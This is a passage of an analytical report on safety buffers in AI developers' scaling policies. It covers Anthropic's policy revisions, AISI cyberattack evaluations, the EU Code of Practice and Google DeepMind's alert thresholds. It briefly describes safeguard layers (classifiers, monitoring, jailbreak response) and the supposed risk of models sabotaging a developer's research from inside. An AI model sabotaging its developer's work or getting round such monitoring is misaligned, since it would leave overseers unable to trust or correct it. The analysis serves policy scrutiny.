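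Several problems limit how far these figures can be trusted. Davidson and colleagues based them on published papers, not their own experiments, and researchers tend to choose benchmarks on which their method does well. Some of the large models used for comparison had been trained inefficiently, which makes the techniques look better than they are. A large gain can also mean only that extra compute does little for that test. Many gains are narrow. For example, training a model on human demonstrations and preferences produced a gain of a factor of more than 3,900 at following instructions, but none on many other language benchmarks. Davidson and colleagues had little confidence in any single estimate, though they thought the set as a whole was informative. They also suspected diminishing returns from combining techniques, so a developer should not simply multiply the factors together.

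The figures date from 2023, but the trend has continued. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training, including letting models use more computation to produce an answer.

The buffer only has to cover such techniques if they are invented after the test, because testers can use the ones that already exist. Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best available. Most of the techniques in the review were also cheap enough to fall under Anthropic's 1 percent rule for ASL-3. Davidson and colleagues also suggested measuring how quickly gains from later techniques accumulate and whether those gains have a ceiling, because developers need to know both to set a sensible buffer.

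The ability to carry out cyberattacks is dangerous in itself. To test it, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", on which a model has to carry out a 32-step attack. Human experts would need about 20 hours, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. In results AISI published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the model) completed it in 6 of 10.

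With so few attempts, luck could explain the difference. If the two versions were equally able and nine of the twenty attempts succeeded, the newer one would have at least six of those successes about 18 percent of the time. A real improvement is more likely because the newer checkpoint also completed a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which AISI had not seen any model do before. Neither network had active defences, and the attacker already had access at the start, so the results do not show that the model could break into a well-guarded company.

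The newer version may have had more training, so better prompting or tools may not fully explain its higher score. The cause hardly matters for the buffer, because The Decoder reports that Anthropic's partners received the newer checkpoint, and anyone who relied on the earlier score would have underrated the model in use. A developer can reduce this risk, and the buffer needed for it, by testing each checkpoint before releasing it.

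Davidson and colleagues note that developers also have less need for a buffer if they monitor what customers do with the model and cut off dangerous adaptations. If the weights are stolen or published, though, the buffer has to cover everything anyone discovers for as long as the model is worth using.

### Errors in forecasting

Calculating a buffer's width requires an estimate of how fast capabilities grow, and recent estimates have quickly become outdated. AISI tracks the difficulty of the hardest cyber tasks that the best models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this difficulty doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, CSO Online (2026) reported. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then showed even greater capability.

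The same formula works for any quantity that grows at a steady rate. Suppose a developer leaves a buffer of factor 4 in task difficulty, which is two doublings, and needs a year to build its safeguards. In November it would have expected the buffer to last 16 months, leaving four months to spare. At the February rate the buffer lasts only 9.4 months, so the safeguards are ready more than two and a half months late. This happens even though the developer made no mistake in its tests or engineering, because the best published estimate went out of date within three months.

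AISI is somewhat reassured by results from METR, which measures the same kind of progress in software engineering. METR's results imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's latest figure. Two groups using different tasks are unlikely to be badly wrong about the current pace in the same way. But a developer whose safeguards take a year to build needs to know the pace a year from now, and this agreement is little help in predicting it.

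Errors in forecasting growth also compound over time. If a developer expects ninefold growth a year and gets twentyfold, it needs a buffer of 20 times instead of 9 for safeguards that take one year to build, and 400 times instead of 81 for those that take two. Forecasts are therefore least reliable for the safeguards that take longest to build, mainly protection against theft.

Some errors come from the measurements behind the forecast. When Astra's results appeared, many reports compared its score of 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW, one of them, later pointed out that the two scores came from different harnesses. A trend drawn through them would have counted the change of software as progress between models. Tests also become too easy as models improve. According to The Decoder, the latest models have saturated AISI's test environment and depart so sharply from earlier trends that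 reliable forecasting becomes uncertain. Once a model succeeds at the hardest task available, testers can't tell how far beyond that level its abilities extend.

A developer can update its forecasts often instead of choosing one very large buffer. Frequent updates also have a drawback, as Anthropic found when it ran tests every three months.

### The safety margin in the European code

In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which turns the margin from a company's own idea into something a regulator can ask about. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies that sign must decide whether the risks from each of their most advanced models are acceptable, and must include a safety margin when they do. The chapter gives no number for it. The margin has to be "appropriate" for the risk and take account of three kinds of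 uncertainty:

- changes in the source of the risk, such as improvements in a model's abilities after the assessment;
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as poor elicitation or a record of inaccurate results from similar assessments;
- safeguards that people get around, switch off or subvert.

Anthropic's 2023 buffer dealt with the first two. It was meant to ensure that safeguards were ready in time, on the assumption that they would work. A signatory to the Code must also leave room for safeguards that fail. The reference to past accuracy is useful too, because it means a company whose earlier tests proved too reassuring should be able to show that it has since widened its margin.

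The time needed to build safeguards is not on the list, but other parts of the chapter deal with it. Signatories must set measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and describe in general terms which safeguards each tier will require. They must also estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier their models have reached, and explain the estimate's assumptions and uncertainties. Together with the margin, these requirements amount to both forms of buffer. However, the description of the next tier's safeguards can be brief, and a company could satisfy this part of the Code without knowing how to build them.

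If a signatory finds the risk unacceptable, it may not develop, sell or use the model until it has made the risk acceptable. It must keep the model off the market, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, as necessary, then add safeguards and repeat the whole assessment. The European Commission also requires a signatory to act when it can reasonably foresee that the risk will soon be unacceptable, so it cannot wait until the model reaches the threshold. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must explain to the Commission's AI Office why the risks are acceptable, give details of its margin, and state the conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

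The Code is a voluntary way for companies to meet mandatory duties under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a company may refuse to sign and show by other means that it complies. The duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025. According to the same overview, enforcement starts on 2 August 2026 and can include requests for information, access to models and recalls. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects leading developers to test and secure their models. The independent experts who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet these duties.

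If the framework gives no number for the margin, any dispute over whether it is too thin will be about what "appropriate" means. The company also defines its own tiers, and where it sets them may matter more than the size of the margin. A wide margin below a very high tier can permit a more dangerous model than a narrow margin below a low one. An official judging how cautious a company is has to look at both the tiers and the margin.

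### What a wide buffer costs

A wider buffer makes the developer react sooner, often to a harmless model. With ninefold annual growth, widening the buffer from 6 to 17 brings the alarm forward by nearly six months. If the alarm stops releases, customers go without useful models for that time, and some of the benefits Bengio and colleagues mention in healthcare, research and education would also come later. With each false alarm, staff also get practice in explaining a warning away and rewriting the test, and they may do the same with a real warning.

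A developer that designs safeguards two years ahead also risks building the wrong ones. This is part of a general problem that Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too soon may entrench measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

Anthropic argued in 2026 that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened. The argument has some force against pausing development, but hardly any against preparing safeguards early. A company that starts security work a year before it has to spends money sooner and loses whatever else those engineers would have done, but it otherwise keeps its lead.

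The main risk of a narrow buffer is that the developer halts too late, and some of the resulting harm is permanent. If a narrow buffer adds a 1% chance of a catastrophe that does $300 billion of damage, which is within the range Anthropic had in mind in 2023, the expected loss is $3 billion, before counting any deaths. Delaying one model by a few months could cost more or less than that. But the developer bears much of the cost of a delay, while a catastrophe would mostly harm people outside the company, so a developer left to itself has reason to choose a narrower buffer than the public would want.

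Much of the conflict comes from using one line for every purpose. A developer could start work on safeguards at a distant line, where a false alarm does little harm, and stop training or releases only at a nearer one. It could also set a separate distant line for each safeguard. If growth is ninefold a year, a set of classifiers that takes three months to build needs a 1.7-fold buffer, while a two-year security programme needs an 81-fold one. With a single sixfold buffer, the developer would start work on the classifiers about seven months earlier than necessary and on security more than a year too late.

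## Claude Opus 4 in 2025: level 3 safeguards as a precaution, and the dispute over level 4

On 15 October 2024 Anthropic replaced its original policy with version 2.0, which dropped the sixfold buffer and required staff to make a convincing case that a model was still well short of every threshold. If they could not, Anthropic would protect the model as though it had crossed one. Seven months later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 under this rule.

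### An argument in place of a fixed distance

Anthropic tested models in two stages. Staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had fully assessed. A model met this standard if it showed a fourfold gain in effective compute in areas relevant to the risks, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning, prompting and tools had accumulated. Anthropic counted those improvements in calendar time because it had no better way to measure them. A model that met either condition received a full assessment, which staff would ideally finish within about a month.

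For the full assessment, staff had to map the most likely routes to a catastrophe and argue that they had not overlooked an important one. Their tests had to give strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills. They also had to try to bring out those skills with the tools and fine-tuning that a realistic attacker could afford, and for this they used a copy of the model without safety training. Finally, they had to forecast how much the results would improve before the next full assessment. These forecasts, which Anthropic called informal, replaced the sixfold buffer.

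In a footnote, Anthropic estimated that the computation used to train leading models had grown about 4.2 times a year since 2018. It put the yearly gain from better algorithms at 2.8 times and from improvements after training at 3 times, though the last figure was an informal guess. Together, these gains multiply to about 35 times a year, or nearly six times in six months (the square root of 35 is 5.9). A developer that kept to that average and tested every six months would use up nearly all of the old sixfold buffer between tests. The fourfold trigger would not prompt an earlier test at that pace, since computation and algorithms alone would take almost seven months to reach it.

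Anthropic also explained what the weapons threshold meant. Staff were to imagine an attacker with funding, up to a year to work and no special expertise, and compare what this person could achieve using the model with what they could achieve using the online resources of 2023. The fixed 2023 baseline prevents a large rise in risk from going unnoticed because it happened in small steps, as it could if staff compared each model only with the one before. Anthropic admitted that the comparison was hard to make in practice.

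The evidence went into a Capability Report for the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who decided whether the case was good enough. They had to share their decision with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before releasing a model. The co-founder Jared Kaplan took over as Responsible Scaling Officer when version 2.0 came out. Anthropic would apply the stronger safeguards even when its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold, if staff could not rule it out. In another footnote, it warned that this situation might last for "a substantial period".

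Anthropic said it made the change because tests fixed in advance could miss new dangers or indicate danger too early, and because its most accurate tests changed so often that it made little sense for the board to approve each one beforehand. It kept part of the compute buffer as an option. If a model fell just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit the next increase in effective compute to less than fourfold until the ASL-3 measures were ready.

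### What critics thought was lost

One commenter on *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum copy of the announcement, accused the company of replacing red lines with the personal judgement of Dario Amodei and Kaplan, and added that a chief executive has a huge incentive to release. Another reader replied that the 2023 policy had not specified any test in full detail either, and that the two executives could only approve or reject a case that staff had already made. The first commenter accepted both corrections and retracted that part of the comment.

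The critic still objected, more narrowly, that the alarm for autonomy now depended on an internal process that the policy barely described. In 2023 it had gone off when a model passed at least half of the tasks. The critic suspected that Anthropic had been "crudely eyeballing the risk" all along, but was disappointed to see the company write this into its rules. The critic also thought some of the new requirements were too vague to argue with. For example, staff had to explain why their tests produced the results they did, which nobody yet knows how to do for most tests of this kind.

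The critic was right that Anthropic had dropped a published pass mark for autonomy, though it was attached to placeholder tasks. The 2023 policy had no pass mark for weapons, and the rewrite arguably made Anthropic more cautious in that area. A model could now stay at ASL-2 only if staff made a good case for it, whereas the 2023 policy had kept it there until it passed a warning evaluation.

The reader who had corrected the critic worried about a different clause. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that weren't ready, Anthropic could use faster or simpler interim measures, provided they gave "the same level of assurance". It might block certain answers, switch to a weaker model for some subjects, or move the weights to an isolated network. It would withdraw the model or delete the weights only if these measures failed, which it expected to be rare. The reader pointed out that there was no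 time limit, so Anthropic could keep selling a model under interim measures indefinitely, even if it never built the required safeguards. Nobody would be worse off if the interim measures were as good, but the same two executives would judge whether they were, with a product already on the market.

### The release of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its most capable model at the time, in May 2025. It was the first Anthropic model to trigger the ASL-3 protections, according to *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Obsolete. Anthropic had not concluded that Opus 4 was over the weapons threshold, but it could not clearly rule out the risk, so it applied the protections as a "precautionary and provisional" step. It said it might return the model to ASL-2 if further testing showed that the model was below the threshold.

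In Anthropic's internal tests, Opus 4 was better than earlier models at advising novices on how to produce biological weapons. Kaplan told TIME that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID or a more dangerous version of the flu, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". This is far from showing that a novice with Opus 4 would succeed, because a beginner could get better advice than earlier models gave and still fail at the laboratory work.

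But Anthropic's own rule required it to show that the model was unlikely to give that much help, even after someone had removed its safety training and equipped it with good tools. It did not need to show that a novice would succeed. Once a model stops failing the easier tests, the developer has to rely on harder and slower ones, or on arguments about steps that no test covers. The developer may then be unable to show convincingly that the model is safe, well before there is convincing evidence that it is dangerous. By Anthropic's account, Opus 4 was in that position.

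### Safeguards prepared seven months earlier

Anthropic could respond quickly because it had started early. In October 2024, alongside version 2.0, Anthropic had published plans for its ASL-3 safeguards. It described four layers of protection against misuse, each intended to catch what got past the one before:

- Access controls decide who gets which protections. Most people use the standard version, while partners whom Anthropic has vetted may get one with adjusted safeguards, for work such as safety testing.
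- Classifiers read each question and score the answer while the model is still writing it, so that they can step in before it is complete.
- Slower monitoring examines conversations afterwards. A small, cheap model might scan everything and pass suspicious cases to a stronger one.
- A rapid-response team handles new jailbreaks. It retrains the classifiers, and if it can't do so at once, it changes the model's instructions in the meantime.

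According to Obsolete, by the release of Opus 4 Anthropic had rolled out "constitutional classifiers" for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and strengthened its jailbreak detection with a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding jailbreaks. To prevent theft, the October plans included removing permanent access to the model weights, requiring a second person to approve temporary access, and planting fake weights as bait for intruders.

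Anthropic had also changed the standard for its misuse safeguards. From version 2.0 onwards, it had to show that attackers with realistic resources were "highly unlikely" to get seriously dangerous help consistently. This replaced the 2023 test by world-class experts. Anthropic deliberately did not fix the number of hours or a pass mark, explaining that these should depend on how well it could monitor use and repair jailbreaks. That is sensible, because a jailbreak closed within an hour matters less than one that works for months, and the 2023 test did not distinguish between them. But leaving the hours and pass mark open also makes it harder for an outsider to tell whether the safeguards passed.

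### Why doubt can serve as a buffer

A rule to act whenever danger cannot be ruled out creates a margin whose width depends on how good the tests are. Suppose a developer measures dangerous ability on a scale where the threshold is 100, and its measurements have a typical error (a standard deviation) of 10 points. If it insists on being 95 percent confident that a model is below 100, it can clear only models that score up to about 84. In general, the highest score it can clear is

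T − z × σ

where T is the threshold, σ the typical error, and z a number that rises with the confidence required. If errors follow the usual bell curve, z is about 0.84 for 80 percent confidence and 1.64 for 95 percent.

| Typical error of the tests | Highest score cleared at 80% confidence | Highest score cleared at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 92 | 84 |
| 20 points | 83 | 67 |

Under the newer rule, the margin widens when tests are poor, as it should, whereas the 2023 buffer was meant to be sixfold regardless of test quality. The newer rule also gives developers a reason to improve their tests, since more accurate tests would let them clear more models.

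The table also shows that lowering the required confidence from 95 to 80 percent cuts the margin roughly in half. Anthropic never gave a percentage. Its policy uses the terms "unlikely" to reach a threshold and "sufficiently" far below it, so two honest people could read the same test results and disagree about whether they met that standard. The calculation also fails if the tests err consistently in one direction. If testers use weak prompts and every score comes out 30 points too low, the developer will be confident in a wrong estimate of the model's capability.

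The rule also differs from the 2023 design in leaving no time to build safeguards. When a developer cannot rule out that a model is over the threshold, the model may already be over it, so the safeguards have to be ready that day. Anthropic had time to build them for Opus 4 because it began preparing in 2024, although no test result had forced it to. A company that copied only the rule could find itself with a model it couldn't show was below the threshold and no safeguards ready to protect it.

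Anthropic could apply the safeguards without being sure they were needed and still inconvenience most customers very little, because the classifiers covered a narrow range of subjects. When precautions are more burdensome, a developer has a stronger incentive to conclude that it can rule out the danger.

In February 2026, under the same version of the policy, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold, which is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. But it conceded that confidently ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". On a strict reading, serious doubt should have led Anthropic to treat the model as over the threshold, as it had treated Opus 4. Instead it kept its finding and published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage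 the company's work. It had promised a few months earlier to publish such reports for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. AI R&D-4 mainly required ASL-3 security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risks of models pursuing the wrong goals, so the report supplied much of what Anthropic would have needed if the model had crossed the threshold. But the report was voluntary, and Anthropic's doubt did not trigger any requirements under the policy.

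### A narrower security standard, days before the release

Version 2.2 of the policy took effect on 14 May 2025, days before Anthropic had to meet the ASL-3 security standard for Opus 4. On its website, Anthropic described the change as a minor revision to a footnote, which concerned theft of the model's weights by the company's own staff.

| | Anthropic, version 2.1 (31 March 2025) | Anthropic, version 2.2 (14 May 2025) |
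|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic would guard against | "most insider risk" | "basic insider risk" |
| Whom it left out | Highly sophisticated insiders whom a state has compromised | All sophisticated insiders, and all insiders whom a state has compromised |

The change is larger than it looks because Anthropic defined a "sophisticated" insider as anyone, regardless of skill, who had permanent access to systems that process the weights or could request temporary access. The standard therefore no longer required protection against an ordinary engineer who worked on those systems and decided to sell a copy of the weights, even if no government was involved. Anthropic still listed employees among the attackers it had to defend against, but these were now mainly employees who would first have to get around the company's access controls.

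Anthropic argued that neither of the dangers behind ASL-3 called for protection against employees who could steal the model's weights. The weapons danger arose when large numbers of users had an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak (a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any question) was more likely to cause that than theft. Relatively few employees could steal the weights, so they did not add much to the risk. With a model able to do a junior researcher's job, Anthropic thought the main danger was that it might sabotage the company from inside, which does not require theft.

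The first argument is reasonable about the probability of theft but does not account for the harm one theft could do. A single employee could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model that Anthropic could not recall, whereas it could close a jailbreak the same day. Criminal and terrorist groups, which the standard still covered, could also bribe or threaten an employee with access, so excluding such employees from the standard opens a route for attackers Anthropic had promised to stop. If, as the second argument implies, theft hardly matters for a model that can replace junior researchers, it is unclear why the policy required ASL-3 security for such a model at all.

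Insiders with legitimate access are hard to stop, and a company could reasonably reserve full protection against them for a higher level. Anthropic said it would keep strengthening these protections as it prepared for higher security standards, and its October plans already included controls aimed at insiders, such as approval by a second person. Unlike the footnote, however, those plans were not binding.

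The timing is the main ground for criticism. A buffer gives staff time to bring the safeguards up to the standard, but a company that edits the standard at the last moment can instead lower it to match its safeguards. Anthropic did not say in the changelog whether it could have met the earlier wording. If it couldn't, its policy also allowed it to delay the release or adopt interim measures that gave equal assurance. If it could, it had little reason to change the footnote that week, and it lost some trust by doing so.

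Anthropic had already lowered its security expectations once that spring. In version 2.0, a single threshold covered both a model that could replace an entry-level researcher and one that could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic required at least ASL-3 security for both, but expected to need enough security to keep out states. In version 2.1, it split the threshold in two and kept the expectation of protection against states only for the second ability. The first now needed only ASL-3 security. In exchange, Anthropic firmly required a written case about misaligned goals, which it had previously only expected to need.

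### Was ASL-4 defined in time?

The dispute that drew the most attention was over the other form of buffer, Anthropic's 2023 promise to define ASL-4 before it trained ASL-3 models. The wording of that promise varied from page to page. On the day Anthropic released Opus 4, Obsolete reported that the company was treating the model as ASL-3 even though the current policy did not publicly define ASL-4.

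Anthropic staff rejected this. One employee replied that the policy stated the thresholds for the next level, and that the company had tested Opus 4 against them before release and found it did not reach them. Lovely answered that the 2023 promise covered more than thresholds, because it also required Anthropic to define "warning sign evaluations" for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model.

Both sides were partly right, and the dispute was partly about the meaning of "ASL". Since October 2024 Anthropic had used the term only for sets of safeguards. Lovely's original sentence was correct in that sense, because the glossary in version 2.2 has entries for the ASL-2 and ASL-3 standards but none for ASL-4. His critics were using the term in the older, looser sense, for the abilities that would make those safeguards necessary. Because the term can be used in either sense, thresholds, tests and safeguards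 have to be checked separately.

| | What Anthropic promised in 2023 | What existed for ASL-4 in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | A definition of ASL-4 abilities | Yes: one for weapons and one for AI research |
| Tests | Warning evaluations, defined before training ASL-3 models | Partly: Anthropic tested Opus 4, but its policy contained no warning evaluation for weapons and only a rough checkpoint for AI research |
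| Safeguards | "ASL-4 measures", in the announcement only | Barely: a one-line aim for security, and nothing on misuse |

#### The thresholds

Anthropic added the weapons threshold, CBRN-4, on 31 March 2025. A model reaches it if it can substantially help the weapons programme of a state with moderate resources. For biology, Anthropic specified that the model would have to enable a team with the skills of newly qualified PhD biologists to come close to a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. The threshold for AI research, AI R&D-5, is an acceleration that fits two average years of progress into one. If effective compute grows 35-fold in an average year, the world's best model would gain roughly a thousandfold in that one year.

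The claim that Anthropic had written thresholds is correct, but the employee misidentified one of them. The employee gave CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4 as the ASL-4 thresholds. Despite its number, AI R&D-4 required only ASL-3 security, and AI R&D-5 required ASL-4. Several readers found this numbering confusing. The mistake probably made no difference to the result for Opus 4, because a model that cannot do a junior researcher's work is unlikely to double the pace of the whole field.

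Whether the thresholds came in time is harder to settle. The 2023 deadline fell during training, when a model first passed the ASL-3 warning evaluation. Lovely's paraphrase, that Anthropic would not release an ASL-3 model before defining ASL-4, makes the deadline sound more lenient than it was. But Anthropic had already moved the deadline in version 2.0, where it promised to add the ASL-4 thresholds to the policy and to assess any model over the ASL-3 thresholds against them before deploying it. It added the thresholds two months before releasing Opus 4 and assessed the model against them before the release, so it kept its word on thresholds under the rule then in force.

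#### The tests

The record on tests is weaker. Anthropic evaluated Opus 4 for CBRN-4 before releasing it, but running tests on a finished model is different from writing down a warning evaluation beforehand. A company that writes the test down first commits to it before knowing the result, and outsiders can then check whether the result triggered the warning. Staff who choose the test once they have the model can more easily explain away a worrying score.

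The policy's closest thing to a warning evaluation was for AI research. Anthropic would consider both research thresholds ruled out if a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. This was the kind of early line Anthropic had promised in 2023, but the policy gave no list of tasks or pass mark, and it set no early line for weapons. The line was also of limited use as a warning for the higher research threshold, AI R&D-5, because models that pass it may still be very far from that threshold and the policy had no further marker in between.

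By then Anthropic no longer said it was bound by this part of the promise. At the end of the changelog for version 2.1, it wrote that it had decided "not to maintain a commitment" to define the next level's evaluations in advance. It explained that thresholds do not fall naturally into levels, so keeping the rule would add needless complexity. Instead, it would reconsider the whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

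It was right about the levels, as the confusion over AI R&D-4 shows, but that is a reason to reword the promise rather than drop it. Anthropic could have promised to publish a warning evaluation for the next weapons threshold before a model passed the one before it, and to do the same for AI research. That would have kept the warning without needing levels. Reconsidering a list of thresholds is useful, but staff can do it without writing any tests.

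#### The safeguards

Neither side had much to cite on this point. For AI R&D-5, Anthropic required at least enough security to protect the weights from theft by states, and thought it might need more. For CBRN-4, it expected to need ASL-4 measures against both theft and misuse, and planned to explain what these were "in a future update". The detailed 2023 policy had not promised that explanation by this stage, so its absence was inconsistent only with the looser wording of the announcement.

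Of the three gaps, this one weakened the buffer most. Anthropic had estimated in 2023 that security against states might take several years to prepare. In version 2.2 it promised to describe the safeguards for each threshold "as soon as feasible", and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached it. A company that waited for that deadline would have only a description of the safeguards when it needed them in place.

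### How openly Anthropic made the change

Lovely first wrote that people could not readily see that Anthropic had dropped the promise, then updated the article to note that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from Anthropic's website, discussed the change. Anthropic had also stated the change plainly in the changelog on the last page of version 2.1. It was less candid in the summary on its website, where it described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new commitment to reconsider thresholds but not the one it replaced. Someone who read only the summary would have thought that Anthropic had added a promise.

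When Lovely asked about the 2023 wording, an Anthropic spokesperson called that policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 rewrite. The documents do not fully support this explanation. In October, Anthropic stopped relying on tests fixed in advance, but its list of changes did not mention the promise to define the next level's evaluations. It did not announce that it had dropped that promise until March 2025.

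The spokesperson also rejected the idea that Anthropic could change its commitments at any time, citing the approval process involving the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. But the Trust had only an advisory role in that process, and as Obsolete noted, it seemed to be behind schedule in choosing directors. TIME had reported that the Trust would choose three of the five directors by November 2024, but in May 2025 Anthropic's website listed only four directors.

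Some readers thought Lovely was making too much of this, since a company should revise its plans as it learns more. He agreed that the change was small compared with lapses at other companies. But he was bothered that Anthropic had used the word "commit", because he thought a commitment that a company can rewrite isn't worth much. In February 2026 an Anthropic employee conceded in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that it had been easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". The employee also pointed out that Anthropic had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

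That warning in the policy does not cover this case. In version 2.2, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection and put the world at serious risk. Anthropic would then admit how high the overall risk was and press the US government to act. It did not cite any competitor when it dropped the promise about evaluations, which was part of the buffer. It dropped the promise because it found the rule awkward to administer, and keeping it at that time would have required writing some tests.

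Anthropic did not publish its planned update explaining the ASL-4 safeguards while version 2.2 was in force. That version lasted until February 2026, when Anthropic stopped setting numbered levels for future models.

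## Google DeepMind's alert thresholds

All four versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework include a safety buffer, but only the first gave its size. Between May 2024 and April 2026, Google also dropped its fixed testing schedule and a clause about pausing work when safeguards were not ready. At least two of its models have set off an alert without, in Google's judgement, reaching the dangerous level the alert warns of.

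### How an alert works

To set a Critical Capability Level, or critical level, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the smallest set of abilities it would need to do so. For example, under version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), a model reaches a critical level for cyberattacks if it helps enough with high-impact attacks, such as stealing sensitive data from a well-defended organisation, that they cost a tenth or less of what they would with the AI tools of 2024.

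Google runs warning evaluations with an alert threshold, which is the result at which it thinks a model might reach the critical level before the next round of tests. If Google set the cyber alert at a fivefold cut in the cost of cyberattacks, a model that cut it sixfold would still be short of the critical level. But its successor might reach that level, so Google would have to respond immediately.

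For AI research, Google may base the alert on how much its models are already accelerating its own work instead of on a test score. It does not expect anyone to put much more effort into speeding up AI research than it does itself. In other fields, outsiders may work harder than Google's testers to draw out a dangerous ability, so the tests have to be cautious.

### The sixfold buffer of 2024

Google DeepMind published version 1.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* on 17 May 2024 and aimed to put it into practice by early 2025. It planned to test models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Google DeepMind (2024) said that testing this often would give it notice before a model reached a critical level.

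Google said in a footnote that, to create the buffer, it would design tests it was confident a model would pass before it came within a sixfold increase in effective compute, or three months of fine-tuning, of the critical level. It estimated that six times the effective compute meant a model roughly 2 to 2.5 times as large.

Google's buffer is therefore the same size as the gap between its tests, since both are sixfold. Anthropic combined a sixfold buffer with a test at every fourfold increase, which guaranteed a remaining factor of 1.5. Google's figures leave almost no guaranteed margin. If the alert line is at 1 and the critical level at 6, a model tested at 0.99 does not trigger the alert, and the next test on the compute schedule comes at 5.94. At ninefold annual growth, the model would reach the critical level less than two days later.

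The buffer might be larger in practice. According to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework is weak and unambitious*, a critical forum post, the footnote means a buffer of at least sixfold, so Google could have chosen tests that gave earlier warning. The three-month rule could also bring a test forward. But a model that has gained fourfold in effective compute and two months of fine-tuning since its last test has reached neither limit, and the combined improvements might still take it over the critical level.

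With so little guaranteed room, Google had to be willing to stop quickly. If a model set off an alert before the safeguards were ready, Google "would put on hold further deployment or development, or implement additional protocols", such as more precise tests. It wanted to ensure that no model reached a critical level without appropriate protection against theft, or was released above that level without safeguards against misuse. More precise tests are reasonable when the alert is crude, but they don't protect a model that really is close to the critical level.

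### What the later versions changed

Google replaced this design in version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, which introduced the term "alert threshold". Version 3.0 followed in September 2025 and version 3.1 in April 2026.

| Version | Size of the buffer | When Google tests | If a model sets off an alert and safeguards aren't ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0, May 2024 | Sixfold effective compute or three months of fine-tuning | At the same intervals | Google "would" hold release or development, or add protocols such as better tests |
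| 2.0, February 2025 | No figure | "Regularly", and after an exceptional jump in ability | The response plan "may involve" a hold |
| 3.0, September 2025 | No figure | For a new frontier model's first external release, then after a material increase in ability | The section on response plans no longer mentions a hold |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Alerts come "marginally earlier" than critical levels | As in 3.0, with an exception for low-risk releases | No mention of a hold; if the model is still distant, Google may update the alert threshold |

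Since version 3.0 of its framework, Google has tied its full assessments to releases instead of to growth in training. It also runs lighter checks on successive checkpoints and says it can monitor a model throughout the model's life. But a full assessment shortly before release may come too late to prevent theft or misuse by staff.

The word "marginally" is hard to reconcile with the alert's purpose. Google still wants an alert to catch any model that might reach a critical level before the next assessment, so a narrow buffer works only if models improve little between assessments. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* dates Gemini 3.1 Pro's card to 19 February 2026. Google announced its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September, more than seven months later. If the difficulty of the hardest cyber tasks that models can complete doubled every 4.7 months, as AISI estimated in February, it would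 have nearly tripled in that time. Google released several smaller Flash models in the meantime, and full assessments of those would shorten the time between assessments.

Google later specified in advance how much security it recommends at each critical capability level. The 2024 version of its framework listed levels of protection against theft without linking them to these capability levels. Version 2.0 linked them, using a scale from RAND. It recommended security level 2 for weapons and cyberattacks, level 3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and level 4 for models that can fully automate it. However, Google added that whether it adopts these protocols might depend on whether other developers do the same.

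The safeguards against misuse are less settled. In version 3.1, Google says it cannot always anticipate the right measures for more advanced models, so it may choose them only once a model reaches the level in question. Anthropic's rule to define the next level first was meant to prevent this.

### What an alert obliges Google to do

After an alert under version 3.1, Google has to assess how close the model is to the critical level, analyse the risk, and then write and carry out a response plan. It involves outside experts "as needed". Most plans will consist mainly of extra safeguards. If Google decides that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead.

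Raising an alert threshold is sensible when a test turns out to be too easy. In the earlier example, Google might find that its test had overstated the savings to attackers, and raise the alert from a fivefold to a sevenfold cut in costs. If Google is wrong about the test, the change narrows its buffer. Version 3.1 does not require Google to publish either value, whereas Anthropic in 2023 had to amend its public policy after a false alarm.

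An alert does not oblige Google to stop anything. The obligations that can stop work begin at the critical level, where they differ by activity:

| Google's finding under version 3.1 | Further training | Use inside Google | Release outside Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert set off, but no critical or tracked level reached | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
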